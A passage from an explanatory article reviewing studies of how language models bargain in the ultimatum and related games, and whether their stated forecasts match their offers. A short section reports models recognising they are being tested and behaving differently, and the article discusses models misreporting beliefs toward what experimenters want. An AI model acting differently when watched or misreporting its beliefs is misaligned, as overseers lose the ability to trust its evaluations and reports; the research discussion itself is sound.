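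Even versions of the same model may differ. In this experiment, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o refused the 85/15 split in nearly half of its runs. Wang and colleagues asked the November 2024 version for the smallest share of $100 it would accept, and it answered $1 in all 100 runs. The questions were different, so the change of version may not have caused the difference in results, but results from one version and one prompt are a weak basis for claims about language models in general.

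### Agents trained to be selfish or moral

Lu and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further on chosen examples) to give it specific preferences. This provides an unusual check on the test because the researchers know which motive they tried to instil.

One agent was trained to maximise its own expected payoff, and another to give equal weight to its own payoff and to what would happen if both players used the same strategy (the Kantian motive). Each agent trained on 400 prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs. The examples included worked calculations of the best choice, assuming that opponents behaved like the people at Tilburg. Neither agent trained on the ultimatum game, so their results in that game show how well what they learned carried over.

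Both agents offered the equal split in every run. The table gives their average forecasts of acceptance and, in brackets, the share of runs in which they accepted the unequal split themselves. The last column comes from a further test of the moral agent without what Lu and colleagues call identity cues. Forecasts above the break-even probability are in bold.

| Unequal split (proposer / responder) | Break-even probability | Self-interested agent | Moral agent | Moral agent without identity cues |
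|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 / 40 | 0.80 | 0.50 (100%) | 0.63 (67%) | **0.86** (96%) |
| 65 / 35 | 0.73 | 0.50 (100%) | 0.69 (72%) | **0.82** (90%) |
| 70 / 30 | 0.67 | 0.49 (96%) | 0.62 (66%) | **0.76** (82%) |
| 75 / 25 | 0.62 | 0.33 (24%) | 0.56 (60%) | **0.77** (84%) |
| 80 / 20 | 0.57 | 0.32 (14%) | 0.26 (26%) | **0.75** (88%) |
| 85 / 15 | 0.53 | 0.31 (0%) | 0.05 (2%) | **0.71** (78%) |

On these averages, the self-interested agent made the payoff-maximising offer in all six games. Its other choices suggest that this was a coincidence rather than strategic fairness produced by training. It cooperated as first player in every prisoner's dilemma, although defecting was more profitable given its forecasts. In the first of those games, defecting would have earned it about 50 points on average and cooperating less than 28.

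Lu and colleagues think the training examples may have caused this, because cooperating first was the best choice in many of them. The agent may have learned to cooperate first without learning to calculate whether that was the best choice. It also failed to act selfishly as a responder, always refusing the 85/15 split and taking 10 points instead of 15.

The moral agent's average forecasts follow its own acceptance rates almost exactly, but an average can give the wrong answer about which offer is best in individual runs. In the 60/40 game, its average forecast of 0.63 makes the equal split the payoff-maximising offer. If it had forecast 0.9 in the 67% of runs where it itself accepted the unequal split, and 0.1 in the rest, the average would have been nearly the same (0.64), but the unequal split would have been the better offer in two thirds of the runs.

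The moral agent without identity cues shows the clearest mismatch in the study between forecasts and offers. Its forecasts favour the unequal split in every game, but it offered half, giving up from 3 points in the first game to 13 in the last. Only risk aversion stronger than the square-root formula implies would explain the equal split in the 80/20 and 85/15 games.

The mismatch is real, but the Kantian motive the agent was trained on doesn't explain it. As explained earlier, that motive gives no reason to avoid proposing an unequal split to an agent that would accept one, and this agent usually accepted unequal splits. Lu and colleagues themselves write that a Kantian proposer makes unequal offers and accepts any offer.

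The offers and forecasts alone don't establish that training made the agent value fair outcomes. The agent may instead have kept GPT-4o's habit of choosing the equal split, or learned to cooperate from the prisoner's dilemmas without learning why.

The estimated preference weights also differ from the training targets. The self-interested agent's weights should all have been zero, but the estimates were 0.22 for β and 0.17 for κ. For the moral agent, κ was 0.41, fairly close to its target of 0.5, but β was 0.44 instead of zero. Lu and colleagues point out that κ is hard to estimate when an agent's forecasts of others resemble its own choices. The training may also have failed to produce the intended preferences, and the estimates alone aren't enough to tell whether the problem lies in the training or the estimation.

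### No full acceptance curve yet

These experiments asked about only one unequal split at a time. No study published by early December 2026 appears to have asked a language-model proposer how likely a responder is to accept each possible offer, then compared those answers with the model's own offer. Such a study could measure excess offers by models, as Bellemare and colleagues' data allow for people.

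Several related studies collect some of the data the test needs. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) compares ten models' offers in the two games. Only five offered more in the ultimatum game, where the other player can refuse. The researchers treat a higher offer there as a sign of strategic behaviour. This comparison can miss strategic reasoning in a model that already gives half in the dictator game, since it has little reason to offer more.

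*Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) collects forecasts, but for a different game. It asks models what fraction of a sum a trusted player will return, and builds a distribution of expectations from repeated answers. A similar method could produce an acceptance curve. However, the prompt addresses the model as someone investigating the experiment, and the model's expectations might differ if it were a player. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) compares models' actions with separately stated beliefs, but in games with hidden information.

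*Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (Yadav, Lan and colleagues, 2025) is less closely related to belief elicitation than its title may suggest. It reports 2,700 ultimatum games with six models, but its "beliefs" are personalities assigned in the prompt (greedy, fair or selfless). Some agents also had to reason about the other player's beliefs, desires and intentions, but they didn't give a probability of acceptance. Agents told to be fair opened with what they labelled a fair proposal in 848 of 900 games. This shows that they followed the role, but not whether an agent without an assigned role would be fair for strategic or intrinsic reasons.

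The most relevant lead is *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026), which varied the stakes and whether the opponent was a human or an AI. An earlier summary of the paper reports that some models offered more than half, and that model proposers gave up a large share of the total payoff, especially when the responder was human. In a later summary, Araujo and Uhlig say that the seemingly altruistic offers reflect the risk of rejection, and they call the models' reasoning puzzling.

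A full set of forecasts would be a demanding test of that explanation. A proposer that offers 60 of 100 euros keeps 40, while an even split would leave it 50. If it cares only about its expected payoff, it should offer 60 only if it believes that offer is at least 1.25 times as likely to be accepted as an even split. Even if it were certain that a responder would accept 60, it would have to believe that at least one responder in five would reject 50.

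## Are a model's stated forecasts accurate and stable?

Adding one instruction lowered GPT-4o's forecasts enough to make its equal splits look selfish. The test is only as reliable as the forecasts it uses, and a forecast can fail in four ways.

| Property | What it requires | How to check it in the ultimatum game |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Forecasts match what responders do | Make each offer to many responders of the kind the agent faces, and compare their acceptance rate with the forecast |
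| Calibration | Of all events given a 70% chance, about 70% happen | Collect forecasts near 70% from many games and partners, and count how many of those offers responders accepted |
| Coherence | Forecasts of related events fit together | Ask about acceptance and rejection in separate conversations, and see whether the answers sum to 100% |
| Stability | The same question gets the same answer | Repeat the question, reword it, and change the order of the options |

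The shape of the believed acceptance curve is also worth checking. An agent that thinks responders are less likely to accept 40 euros than 30 has probably misread something. A fall in the curve for offers above an even split is not a concern, because many Dutch responders refused such offers.

### Wrong beliefs and wrong reports

A forecast doesn't have to be accurate for the test to work, as Ann's case showed. In the 80/20 game, GPT-4o forecast that 61% of others would accept the unequal split, although it accepted that split itself in 96% of runs. If the other participants had been copies of GPT-4o, it would have given up about 27 points on average each time it offered an equal split. By its own forecast, it gave up less than 3. The smaller figure is the relevant one for judging motive, because a proposer can't respond to an acceptance rate it doesn't know. The larger figure is how much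 more a better-informed agent could have earned.

A misreported forecast spoils the test because the calculation uses a number the agent did not base its offer on. Suppose an agent privately shares Agent A's pessimism and offers 50 euros, but states Agent B's optimistic forecasts. The test would show that the offer is 30 euros too high and loses the agent 18.50 euros, when it is actually 10 euros too high and loses 2 euros.

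An inaccurate forecast may be an honest mistake or a false report, and we can't tell which from the inaccuracy alone. Incoherent or unstable forecasts are better warning signs of a false report, since no single expectation could produce two contradictory answers. But a model can also give the same coherent forecast every time without having used it to choose an offer.

### Accuracy depends on who the responder is

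An agent may know a lot about human responders and still be wrong about an AI one. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) introduced a set of experiments called SILICA and ran it on twelve small open-weight models. In one experiment, the models responded to fixed offers of 10, 20, 25, 30, 33, 37, 40, 45 and 50 points out of 100, with 20 games at each offer. A responder that refused got nothing in the standard version and 40 points in the other. In that second version, a responder maximizing its points would refuse any offer below 40 and accept any offer above 40.

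Only R1-Distill, the one model of the twelve trained to reason before answering, had its threshold there. It refused offers of 10 to 37 in more than 95% of games and accepted offers of 40 and above. Three models had no threshold. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions, even 10 points when refusing would have earned 40. Qwen1.5 and Gemma-2 refused nearly every offer in the standard game, where accepting always earns more.

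A proposer that expected these models to behave like people would often be wrong. Against Qwen3-8B, the smallest offer earns the most, while against Gemma-2 hardly any offer earns anything. These are small models, and Bin Tareaf warns that the results don't establish how frontier models behave. But when Araujo and Uhlig asked six models for the smallest share they would accept, the averages ranged from 0.2% for GPT-5 mini to 47% for Mistral-7B. A proposer told only that its partner is "another artificial intelligence model" can't accurately forecast how both of these models would respond.

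Araujo and Uhlig did not ask proposers for forecasts, so they used their own assumptions to calculate how much money the models gave up. This is another instance of Manski's problem, because the analysts' beliefs replace the agent's. They assumed that a human responder would accept 25% of the sum, and that an AI responder would have the same threshold as the proposing model. If a human would accept 25%, a proposer that offers an even split gives up a third of its possible payoff, because it keeps 50% when it could have kept 75%. But a proposer that expected people to refuse anything below half would have given up nothing by its own forecast.

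### How well models predict people

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) reports the closest large test of whether models can predict human acceptance. Its data include 1,788 of people's decisions to accept or refuse proposals in a bargaining game where the two sides took turns proposing. The researchers compared the probabilities that each model gave to the words for accepting and refusing, instead of asking the models for forecasts.

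Shapira and colleagues tested 120 pairs of models. One model in each pair had only learned to continue text, and the other had been trained further to give answers that people approve of. The model without the further training predicted people's behaviour better in 75 of 79 usable comparisons on the bargaining game. In simple games that people played only once, the further-trained models predicted better, by about four comparisons to one. They also predicted better in the first round of the longer games. Shapira and colleagues think the further training pulls predictions towards how people ought to behave, and that this matches people's first moves better than it matches long exchanges of retaliation and favours.

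The ultimatum game has a single round, so the usual chat models may be at less of a disadvantage there. However, in the study's single-round games, both players chose at once, and neither accepted or refused an offer.

The researchers scored predictions by correlation, which rewards a model for assigning higher probabilities to decisions that are more likely to be acceptances. This standard is too easy for an acceptance curve, because almost any forecaster knows that responders prefer 40 euros to 10. The correlation between Agent A's and Agent B's forecasts is 0.94, yet the payoff-maximising offer is 40 euros under A's forecasts and 20 under B's.

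### A person or another AI?

Models seem to expect different behavior from people than from AI systems. In *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, Kim (2025) had 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google play a game in which everyone guesses a number from 0 to 100 and the guess closest to two thirds of the average wins. Each model played 50 times for each of three descriptions of its opponents. For 21 of the models, the typical guess was about 20 against humans and 0 against other AI models. The other seven showed no clear difference or an odd pattern.

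A guess of 20 makes sense if the player expects the average to be about 30, and a guess of 0 makes sense only if the player expects nearly everyone else to guess close to 0. Kim inferred these expectations from the guesses without asking for forecasts. This inference is safer than in the ultimatum game, because a player who wants to win the guessing game has no reason to be generous.

Offers also change with the partner. Araujo and Uhlig found that, after allowing for the stakes and whether the model was advising a person, DeepSeek-R1-Distill offered human responders 27 percentage points more than AI responders, while Gemma offered humans 24 points less. Three of the other four models also offered humans significantly more. We can't tell from offers alone whether the models expected humans to be more demanding or wanted to treat them better. Asking for a forecast about each kind of responder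 would help separate these explanations.

Human responders may in turn treat an AI proposer differently from a human one. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a survey of 15 studies, covers a laboratory experiment with a similar guessing game, in which people chose significantly lower numbers against language models than against other people. A forecast question should therefore specify who the responder is and whether they know the proposer is an AI.

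### Calibration

Even a recent frontier model can be badly calibrated. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model stated its chances of resolving each of 87 open conjectures in geometry. Its average forecast was 62%, but it resolved only nine, or 10%. It would have scored better under the quadratic scoring rule by answering 50% every time. Its forecasts were more useful for ranking the conjectures. When a conjecture it resolved was compared with one it didn't, the resolved one had the higher forecast about 71% of the time.

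A model's forecasts of its own success may differ from its forecasts of a partner's choices. Still, the result shows that a model can rank events fairly well while giving them probabilities that are far too high, and the payoff calculation depends on those probabilities.

Good calibration across all offers is also weak evidence that an agent's forecast acceptance curve is accurate, unless it holds separately for low and high offers. The Dutch responders' acceptance rate, averaged over the eight possible offers, was 52%. An agent that forecast 52% for every offer would be perfectly calibrated across those eight questions, but its payoff-maximising offer would be zero.

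Consistent answers can be miscalibrated. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), a study of how models put uncertainty into words, found that GPT-5.4 chose its phrases very consistently. But like the other models, it kept to a narrow range of moderate phrases however uncertain the outcome was. Raising the temperature improved calibration but made answers less consistent. Part of the measured miscalibration may reflect the scoring, which penalised models for not using extreme phrases, even where caution was sensible.

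### Coherence

Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested whether a model's probabilities for a statement and its negation sum to one. They used 160 questions, such as whether one sentence follows from another. Each had three possible labels, and the researchers asked the model separately whether a label was correct and whether it was not.

When Qwen3.8-27B stated probabilities for a statement and its negation, their sum differed from 100% by 12 percentage points on average. When the researchers instead read the probabilities from the first word of the model's reply, the average difference was 29 points. The stated probabilities usually added up to nearly 100%, but in 57 of 480 pairs the model put both the statement and its negation on the same side of 50%. An acceptance forecast with that error would not show whether the model expected its partner to accept, so researchers should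 check individual answers as well as the average.

Qwen3.8-27B answered with its reasoning mode off, and other models do better. Li and colleagues cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5 passed this kind of check almost perfectly. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) found that the probabilities of seven recent models almost always summed to one, so he turned to a harder check.

Suppose Agent B thinks its responder is easy-going with probability 0.6 and demanding with probability 0.4. It expects an easy-going responder to accept 20 euros with probability 0.95, and a demanding one with probability 0.70. Its overall forecast should then be 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.70, or 0.85. Potash asked for such components in separate conversations, using questions about unreliable news sources, machine faults and similar subjects, then compared the direct answer with the one the components implied.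 He worded some questions three ways to separate persistent inconsistency from noise that averaging would remove.

The table gives his results in log-odds, a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. Bold marks persistent inconsistency that is statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Model | Average gap | Persistent inconsistency | Noise from rewording |
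|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | **0.08** | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | **0.27** | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | **0.28** | 0.50 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | **0.35** | 0.64 |

For the best two models, the average gap was less than 2 percentage points. GLM and Gemini had the same average gap for different reasons. Averaging over several wordings would remove much of GLM's gap, but Gemini's would remain. A fixed correction would help little, because most of the persistent error varied from question to question. Models that reasoned longer were no more coherent.

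In every model, larger gaps went with less accurate answers. A researcher who doesn't know the true acceptance rates could therefore use this check to find doubtful forecasts. Passing the check doesn't show that a forecast is accurate, because an agent's forecasts can be coherent and still be wrong about how the actual responders behave.

### Stability under rewording

Presenting the same information in a different form usually has no significant effect on a model's behaviour, but the effect can be large when it occurs. Bin Tareaf found significant shifts in 8 of 71 comparisons that changed only the form of the prompt, and in 56 of 111 that changed what the models were told or how they were asked to think. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, listing the two actions in the opposite order lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points and Llama-3.1's by 40. Asking Qwen3-8B to reason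 step by step lowered its cooperation by 99 points.

These figures are about choices, and forecasts might be steadier. But Potash's noise estimates suggest that probabilities from recent models still change with the wording. Little is known about forecasts of whether a partner will accept an offer.

Repeating one prompt is a weak check of stability. Araujo and Uhlig cut their repetitions from 100 to 50 because the answers varied so little. But the larger Llama model's estimated offer in a $10 game with an AI responder fell from about 92% to 20% when it was advising a person instead of playing for itself.

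A better design varies the prompt details that shouldn't affect the answer and averages over them. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), a study of a simple guessing game, varied the letters that stood for the actions and the order in which they were listed. It collected 120 replies per decision from each of three frontier models, ten for each version of the prompt. For a choice that a model makes half the time, 120 replies give a margin of error of about nine percentage points. A researcher could do the same with forecasts, listing acceptance first in half the prompts and rejection first in the rest, and presenting the offers in both rising and falling order.

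### Reciting the textbook result

Language models are trained on many descriptions of the ultimatum game. A model asked for a forecast could therefore repeat the well-known finding that about half of people refuse offers below 20%. That forecast might be accurate, coherent and stable even if the model did not use it to choose its offer.

In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) warned that a model may simply repeat data from an earlier experiment. They wrote new material for three of their four simulated studies, but not for the ultimatum game. Barrie and Törnberg (2025) make a stronger claim in the title of *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, a critique of a study in which groups of models seemed to develop shared conventions.

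Bin Tareaf gave responders 40 points for refusing an offer, which made the familiar answer wrong and so helped distinguish recall from calculation. Qwen3-32B had no threshold in the standard game. In the new version, it refused offers of 30 or less but accepted 33 and 37, losing 7 and 3 points. Its threshold was close to the one-third share that researchers usually report for people, and below the payoff-maximising threshold of 40. Bin Tareaf calls this the clearest case of a memorised boundary.

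Araujo and Uhlig concluded from the models' written explanations that merely copying the literature, which they call "Parrot Mode", plays little or no role. That evidence is weak because, as they caution, such explanations don't reliably show how a model arrived at its offer. In SILICA, whether a model could name the experiment when asked did not predict its behaviour. Asking a model to name the game is therefore not a reliable way to tell whether it is reproducing known results or working from the payoffs.

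Quick agreement is also easy to mistake for memory. Bin Tareaf first concluded that several models had recalled a naming convention, because their agents agreed on a name almost at once. But all the agents had seen the same names in the same order. When each agent got its own shuffled list, most groups still agreed but took about one and a half to two and a half times as long, so some of the speed had come from the shared order.

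The same method would work for forecasts. A researcher could tell a proposer that its responder gets 40 euros for refusing, then ask how likely the responder is to accept 30. An agent that reasons from the payoffs should give a much lower forecast than in the standard game. If its forecast doesn't change, the agent is probably reciting a memorized answer.

### Recognising a test

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) searched for passages in which frontier models wrote that they might be in an evaluation, and found them in a number of its tests, though very rarely. The study treats its count as a lower bound, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

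Recognition can change behaviour. The same study describes an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic altered the internal activity of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make it less likely to express such suspicions. In some cases, this made the model more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to encourage misbehaviour.

The evidence here includes no comparable experiment on offers and forecasts, but a model could easily recognize the ultimatum game as an experiment, since people rarely face such ultimatums outside a laboratory. If recognition makes the model more generous without changing its forecast, the excess offer is real but may disappear when the model negotiates for a firm. If recognition instead shifts the model's reported rejection rates toward those the experimenter appears to want, the excess offer calculated from them is wrong.

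A researcher can look for both effects by putting the same payoffs into a realistic negotiation with a supplier and comparing the excess offers with those in the experiment. A change in the forecast alone would not be suspicious, because suppliers may really differ from experimental subjects.

### How reporting errors change the result

How much a misreport matters depends on its pattern. Suppose Agent B offers 50 euros and actually believes that responders would accept offers of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 euros with probabilities of 0.70, 0.85, 0.95, 0.98 and 0.99. The table shows the test's result if B reported different probabilities.

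| Error in B's report | Payoff-maximising offer | Excess offer | Payoff forgone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 30 | 18.50 |
| Every probability a tenth lower (0.85 becomes 0.765) | 20 | 30 | 16.65 |
| Every probability 20 points lower | 30 | 20 | 13.00 |
| Only the forecast for 20 euros is 3 points lower | 30 | 20 | 17.00 |
| Only the forecast for 10 euros is 10 points higher | 10 | 40 | 22.50 |
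| B reports Agent A's forecasts | 40 | 10 | 2.00 |
| B halves every forecast below the even split | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The payoff-maximising offer is sensitive to small forecast errors, moving from 20 to 30 if B understates a single forecast by about two percentage points (0.14 in log-odds). Noise from rewording exceeded that for all seven models in Potash's study, although his figures measure the gap between a direct answer and several others combined. The payoff forgone is less sensitive, falling by only 1.50 euros when B understates the same forecast by three percentage points.

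Errors of similar size at every offer have a limited effect on the test. Even if B understated every probability by 20 points, more than the average miss in Qwen3.8-27B's stated probabilities, its even split would still cost it 13 euros. The even split would look selfish only if B understated its forecasts for low offers much more than its forecast for half.

A model can produce that pattern by reciting textbook findings or by justifying its own offer. If it expected an easy-going partner but repeats what textbooks report about rejected low offers, it will understate the chance that a low offer is accepted. It will also understate that chance if it defends an even split by claiming that anything less was too risky. Averaging repeated answers would not remove either error, because the model would make it every time.

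## Does a model act on the forecasts it states?

A model can state accurate, coherent and stable forecasts and still choose its offers without using them. Its offers would then be the same whatever it expected, so comparing them with its forecasts would reveal little about its motive. GPT-4o's offers hardly changed when its forecasts fell, which suggests that this can happen. To test whether models act on their beliefs, some researchers measure a model's beliefs and check whether its choices fit them, while others change the beliefs and check whether the choices change too.

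### Decoding a belief

Sobotka and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of beliefs and choices. They had Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B play three games that required inferring something hidden. In a repeated matrix game, the model and its opponent each chose A or B, and a table in the prompt gave the points for every combination. The opponent chose A with a fixed probability, which the model had to estimate from earlier rounds. In a simplified poker game, the model had to infer its opponent's card. In The Chameleon, players take turns giving one-word clues to a secret word that all but one of them, the chameleon, know. The others try to identify the chameleon, who tries to work out the word.

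While a language model processes a prompt, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into an estimate, such as the probability that the opponent will choose A. The researchers found the weights by training the probe on games where they knew the right answer. For the matrix games, they trained the probe on 65% of 4,000 games, used 15% to choose settings and tested it on the remaining 20%.

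The probe is deliberately simple, so that it can't do much inference of its own. To check this, the researchers trained an equally simple predictor directly on the moves and payoffs in the prompt. It estimated the opponent's strategy almost as well as the probe did, since this mostly means counting past moves. But it did no better than chance at working out the game's equilibrium or which of two described types the opponent was. The probe did much better on these two tasks, so the model had probably worked out the answers itself.

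The researchers also gave each model the same record of play and asked it to state its estimate. The probes were more accurate than the stated estimates in four of the five tasks: predicting the opponent's strategy, the equilibrium, the hidden card and the chameleon's identity. The stated estimates were more accurate for the secret word, but the researchers couldn't train an ordinary probe for that task and had to use a cruder method.

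A model's stated forecast can therefore be less accurate than the information it has when it acts. If the model uses that better information to choose an offer, a best response calculated from the stated forecast may be the wrong benchmark for the offer.

### How much better the models could have played

Sobotka and colleagues calculated the best response to the decoded belief in each matrix game. Against the opponent's real strategy, this response would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. The figure mostly reflects how good the decoded beliefs were. It doesn't show that the models nearly always chose badly, because the researchers credited each model with the average payoff from its choice probabilities. A model that chose the better action 90% of the time would still earn less than a player who always chose it.

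A more useful measure places the model's earnings on a scale from random choice (0%) to perfect play (100%). Llama 3.1 70B scored 34.4%, the same as a player who picked the better action about two thirds of the time regardless of the stakes. Two thirds is slightly below the rough human standard of three quarters for games with two options, but the human figure compares people's choices with their own forecasts, not with the opponent's real strategy.

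Lack of information explains little of Llama's shortfall. Best-responding to its decoded beliefs would have achieved 96.2% of the improvement possible with perfect knowledge of the opponent. The models would also have earned more by best-responding to their stated beliefs.

Fairness is not needed to explain the shortfall either, because the researchers found that Llama favoured the letter A. Llama often gave the best response to the decoded belief a probability above 90% when that response was A, but a much lower and more variable probability when it was B. The bias stayed with the letter A even when the researchers listed B first. Some concern for the opponent could still have influenced the choices, since the prompt showed the opponent's points, although it also told the models that all players wanted to maximise their points.

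The payoffs were random, so choosing A was no kinder to the opponent than choosing B. But in an ultimatum game where A always means an even split, the same bias toward A would look like fairness, which is another reason to swap the labels between runs.

A good choice also doesn't prove that the model formed the relevant belief. In one variation, Llama faced one of two types of opponent, which differed only in their payoffs. It chose the best response to the true type 94% of the time, even though the type was harder to decode than in some other variations. The researchers suggest that Llama may have reacted directly to past moves and payoffs without first identifying the opponent. A proposer could likewise make the payoff-maximising offer without forecasting anything.

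### Does the model use the belief that a probe finds?

One objection to these results is that the model's choice may not depend on the information the probe decodes. If so, a gap between the decoded belief and the choice would not show that the model failed to act on its beliefs.

Sobotka and colleagues reply that their payoff comparison holds even if the model ignores the decoded belief, because the information was available just before the choice, in a form that later layers could easily read, and using it would have earned the model more. This is a good answer for judging how well the model plays, but it doesn't help infer a motive. If a proposer ignored the information, the best response to that information can't explain its offer.

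For a more direct test of whether the models used the decoded beliefs, the researchers changed those beliefs, a technique called steering. They added a multiple of the probe's weights to the model's internal activity, pushing it towards the pattern that the probe decodes as, for example, an opponent who usually plays A. They then checked whether the model's choices moved closer to those it made against an opponent who really played that way. In the matrix games, the choices moved in the expected direction in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. Steering did no better than chance in The Chameleon, where the researchers had to use the cruder method, or with gpt-oss 20B in the poker game.

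The decoded beliefs therefore seem to influence choices in matrix games, but only weakly. A weak effect is hard to interpret because the model may hold the same belief in other forms that the steering didn't change. Steering might also alter something besides the belief, so even a strong effect would need checking.

Writing the decoded belief into the prompt changed the models' choices substantially, but it didn't consistently increase their payoffs. A model can evidently react to a belief without making the best response to it.

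Researchers could also try steering in the ultimatum game. They would show a model past decisions by responders with different minimum acceptable offers, then train a probe to predict the minimum. If steering the model towards a lower minimum reduced its offers, that would be evidence that its expectations about the responder influence what it offers.

### Commercial models do better in simple games

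Outside researchers can't access the internals of the leading commercial models, so Sobotka and colleagues could test these models only on their stated beliefs. They used GPT-5.4 mini, which answered immediately, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing first.

GPT-5.4 mini mostly acted on its stated beliefs when it had two possible actions. Best-responding to those beliefs would have raised its expected payoff in only 8.5% of games. With three actions, this rose to 28.1% of games. An ultimatum game with many possible offers might produce even more mismatches between beliefs and actions, including some unrelated to fairness.

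The researchers report this payoff comparison only for GPT-5.4 mini. The two reasoning models stated more accurate beliefs in almost every task and mostly avoided the bias towards particular letters. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote down its estimate of the opponent's strategy while reasoning, which may have helped it act on that estimate.

### Watching beliefs and choices form

When a model reasons in writing, researchers can follow its belief and its intended choice as they develop. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, did this with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a medium-sized reasoning model. The model played 250 repeated prisoner's dilemmas of 30 rounds each against five kinds of opponent. Two never changed their choice, and one chose at random. Tit-for-tat copied the model's previous move, and grim cooperated until the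 model defected, then defected in every later round.

The researchers made copies of the conversation, with one cut off after each sentence of the model's reasoning. In each copy, they asked the model two multiple-choice questions, one about which kind of opponent it faced and one about whether it would cooperate or defect. They recorded the probability the model gave to each answer.

The belief about the opponent usually settled before the choice did. Against an opponent who always defected, the belief typically stopped changing 29% of the way through the reasoning. Against tit-for-tat, which is harder to recognise, it typically stopped changing at 88%. The choice typically settled at 98%. For all five opponents, changes in the belief also predicted later changes in the intended choice better than the reverse.

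If the belief guided the choice, we would expect the model to describe its opponent before choosing a move, but the order alone doesn't prove that it did. Written answers to game theory problems usually describe the opponent before recommending a move, and the model may have learned to follow that order. Tirapongprasert and colleagues removed individual sentences from the reasoning and found that some strongly affected later ones, but they did not directly change the model's belief about its opponent to see whether its choice changed too.

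The model could also choose well with a wrong belief. After reasoning, it correctly identified the random opponent only 26% of the time but gave the optimal choice, defecting, an average probability of 87%. It tended to defect when it was unsure, which happened to be optimal against this opponent. Against tit-for-tat, reasoning reduced the average probability of the optimal choice from 71% to 35%. In almost 95% of the tit-for-tat rounds where its final answer named the wrong opponent, the model had identified the right one earlier.

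A forecast made before the model reasons may therefore differ from the expectation behind its final choice. For the fairness test, a researcher could let a proposer finish reasoning, copy the conversation just before it makes its offer, and ask for an immediate forecast in the copy. This would pair a forecast with an offer from the same run without letting either answer affect the other.

Reading a model's written reasoning can't replace asking the model what it expects its partner to do. Tirapongprasert and colleagues also used a method that estimates which words a model's internal activity is making more likely. In 71% of rounds, this method detected words about punishment or retaliation that never appeared in the written reasoning. A proposer that never mentions rejection could therefore still be influenced by the risk of it. However, detecting these words doesn't show that they affected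 the choice, and the study covers only one model.

### When the prompt supplies the belief

A researcher can put a belief in the prompt instead of measuring one. Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025) tried this with the trust game in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*. The first player has $10 and chooses how much to send to the second. The second player receives triple that amount and decides how much to return.

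The researchers asked three models how traits such as age and openness would affect how much people send. The models then played as the first player, taking the roles of 50 invented people with different traits. The study tests whether models act on a belief written in the prompt. It doesn't test whether they make best responses, because the beliefs were about the simulated person's own behaviour, not the partner's.

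The table shows how closely the behaviour matched the beliefs. A value of 1 means the amounts sent followed the predicted ranking exactly, and 0 means no relationship. In the last two rows, the researchers altered the model's own beliefs before adding them to the prompt, and the values show how closely the behaviour matched the altered beliefs.

| Belief in the prompt | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 27B |
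|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| The model's own | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Slightly altered | 0.30 | −0.14 | 0.08 |
| Strongly altered | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.14 |

Reminding the two Llama models of their own beliefs made their behaviour more consistent with those beliefs, but it made Gemma's behaviour less consistent. None of the models followed the altered beliefs closely. The exact correlations are uncertain because many traits had only a few levels, and swapping two levels can change a correlation a lot.

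Researchers therefore can't assume that a model will act on a belief just because the prompt contains it. Models might accept a record of responders' past decisions more readily than an invented claim about how age affects generosity, but this needs checking.

The models also predicted what their own character would send in later rounds, against partners who returned a fixed amount. Their errors mostly grew as they predicted further ahead.

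### Telling negotiators about their partner

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, gave models accurate information about a partner. Their benchmark, TERMS-Bench, has a model negotiate a price with a simulated buyer or seller. The partner has a price limit, a level of urgency and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance, all hidden from the model. The partner never accepts an offer beyond its limit. For any other offer,

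probability of acceptance = 1 / (1 + exp(−g))

where g is a score that increases as the offer improves for the partner and as the deadline approaches. It is also higher for more urgent partners and depends on how the model has been making concessions. The researchers know this formula, but the model doesn't.

Thirteen language models each negotiated 1,800 times and reported their beliefs about the partner's limit, urgency and stance. More accurate beliefs did not reliably lead to better deals. The table compares four of the models. Each model's share of the gains is averaged over all negotiations where a deal was possible.

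| Model | Error in stated beliefs | Share of available gains |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 0.212 | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.222 | 69% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.251 | 19% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.271 | 64% |

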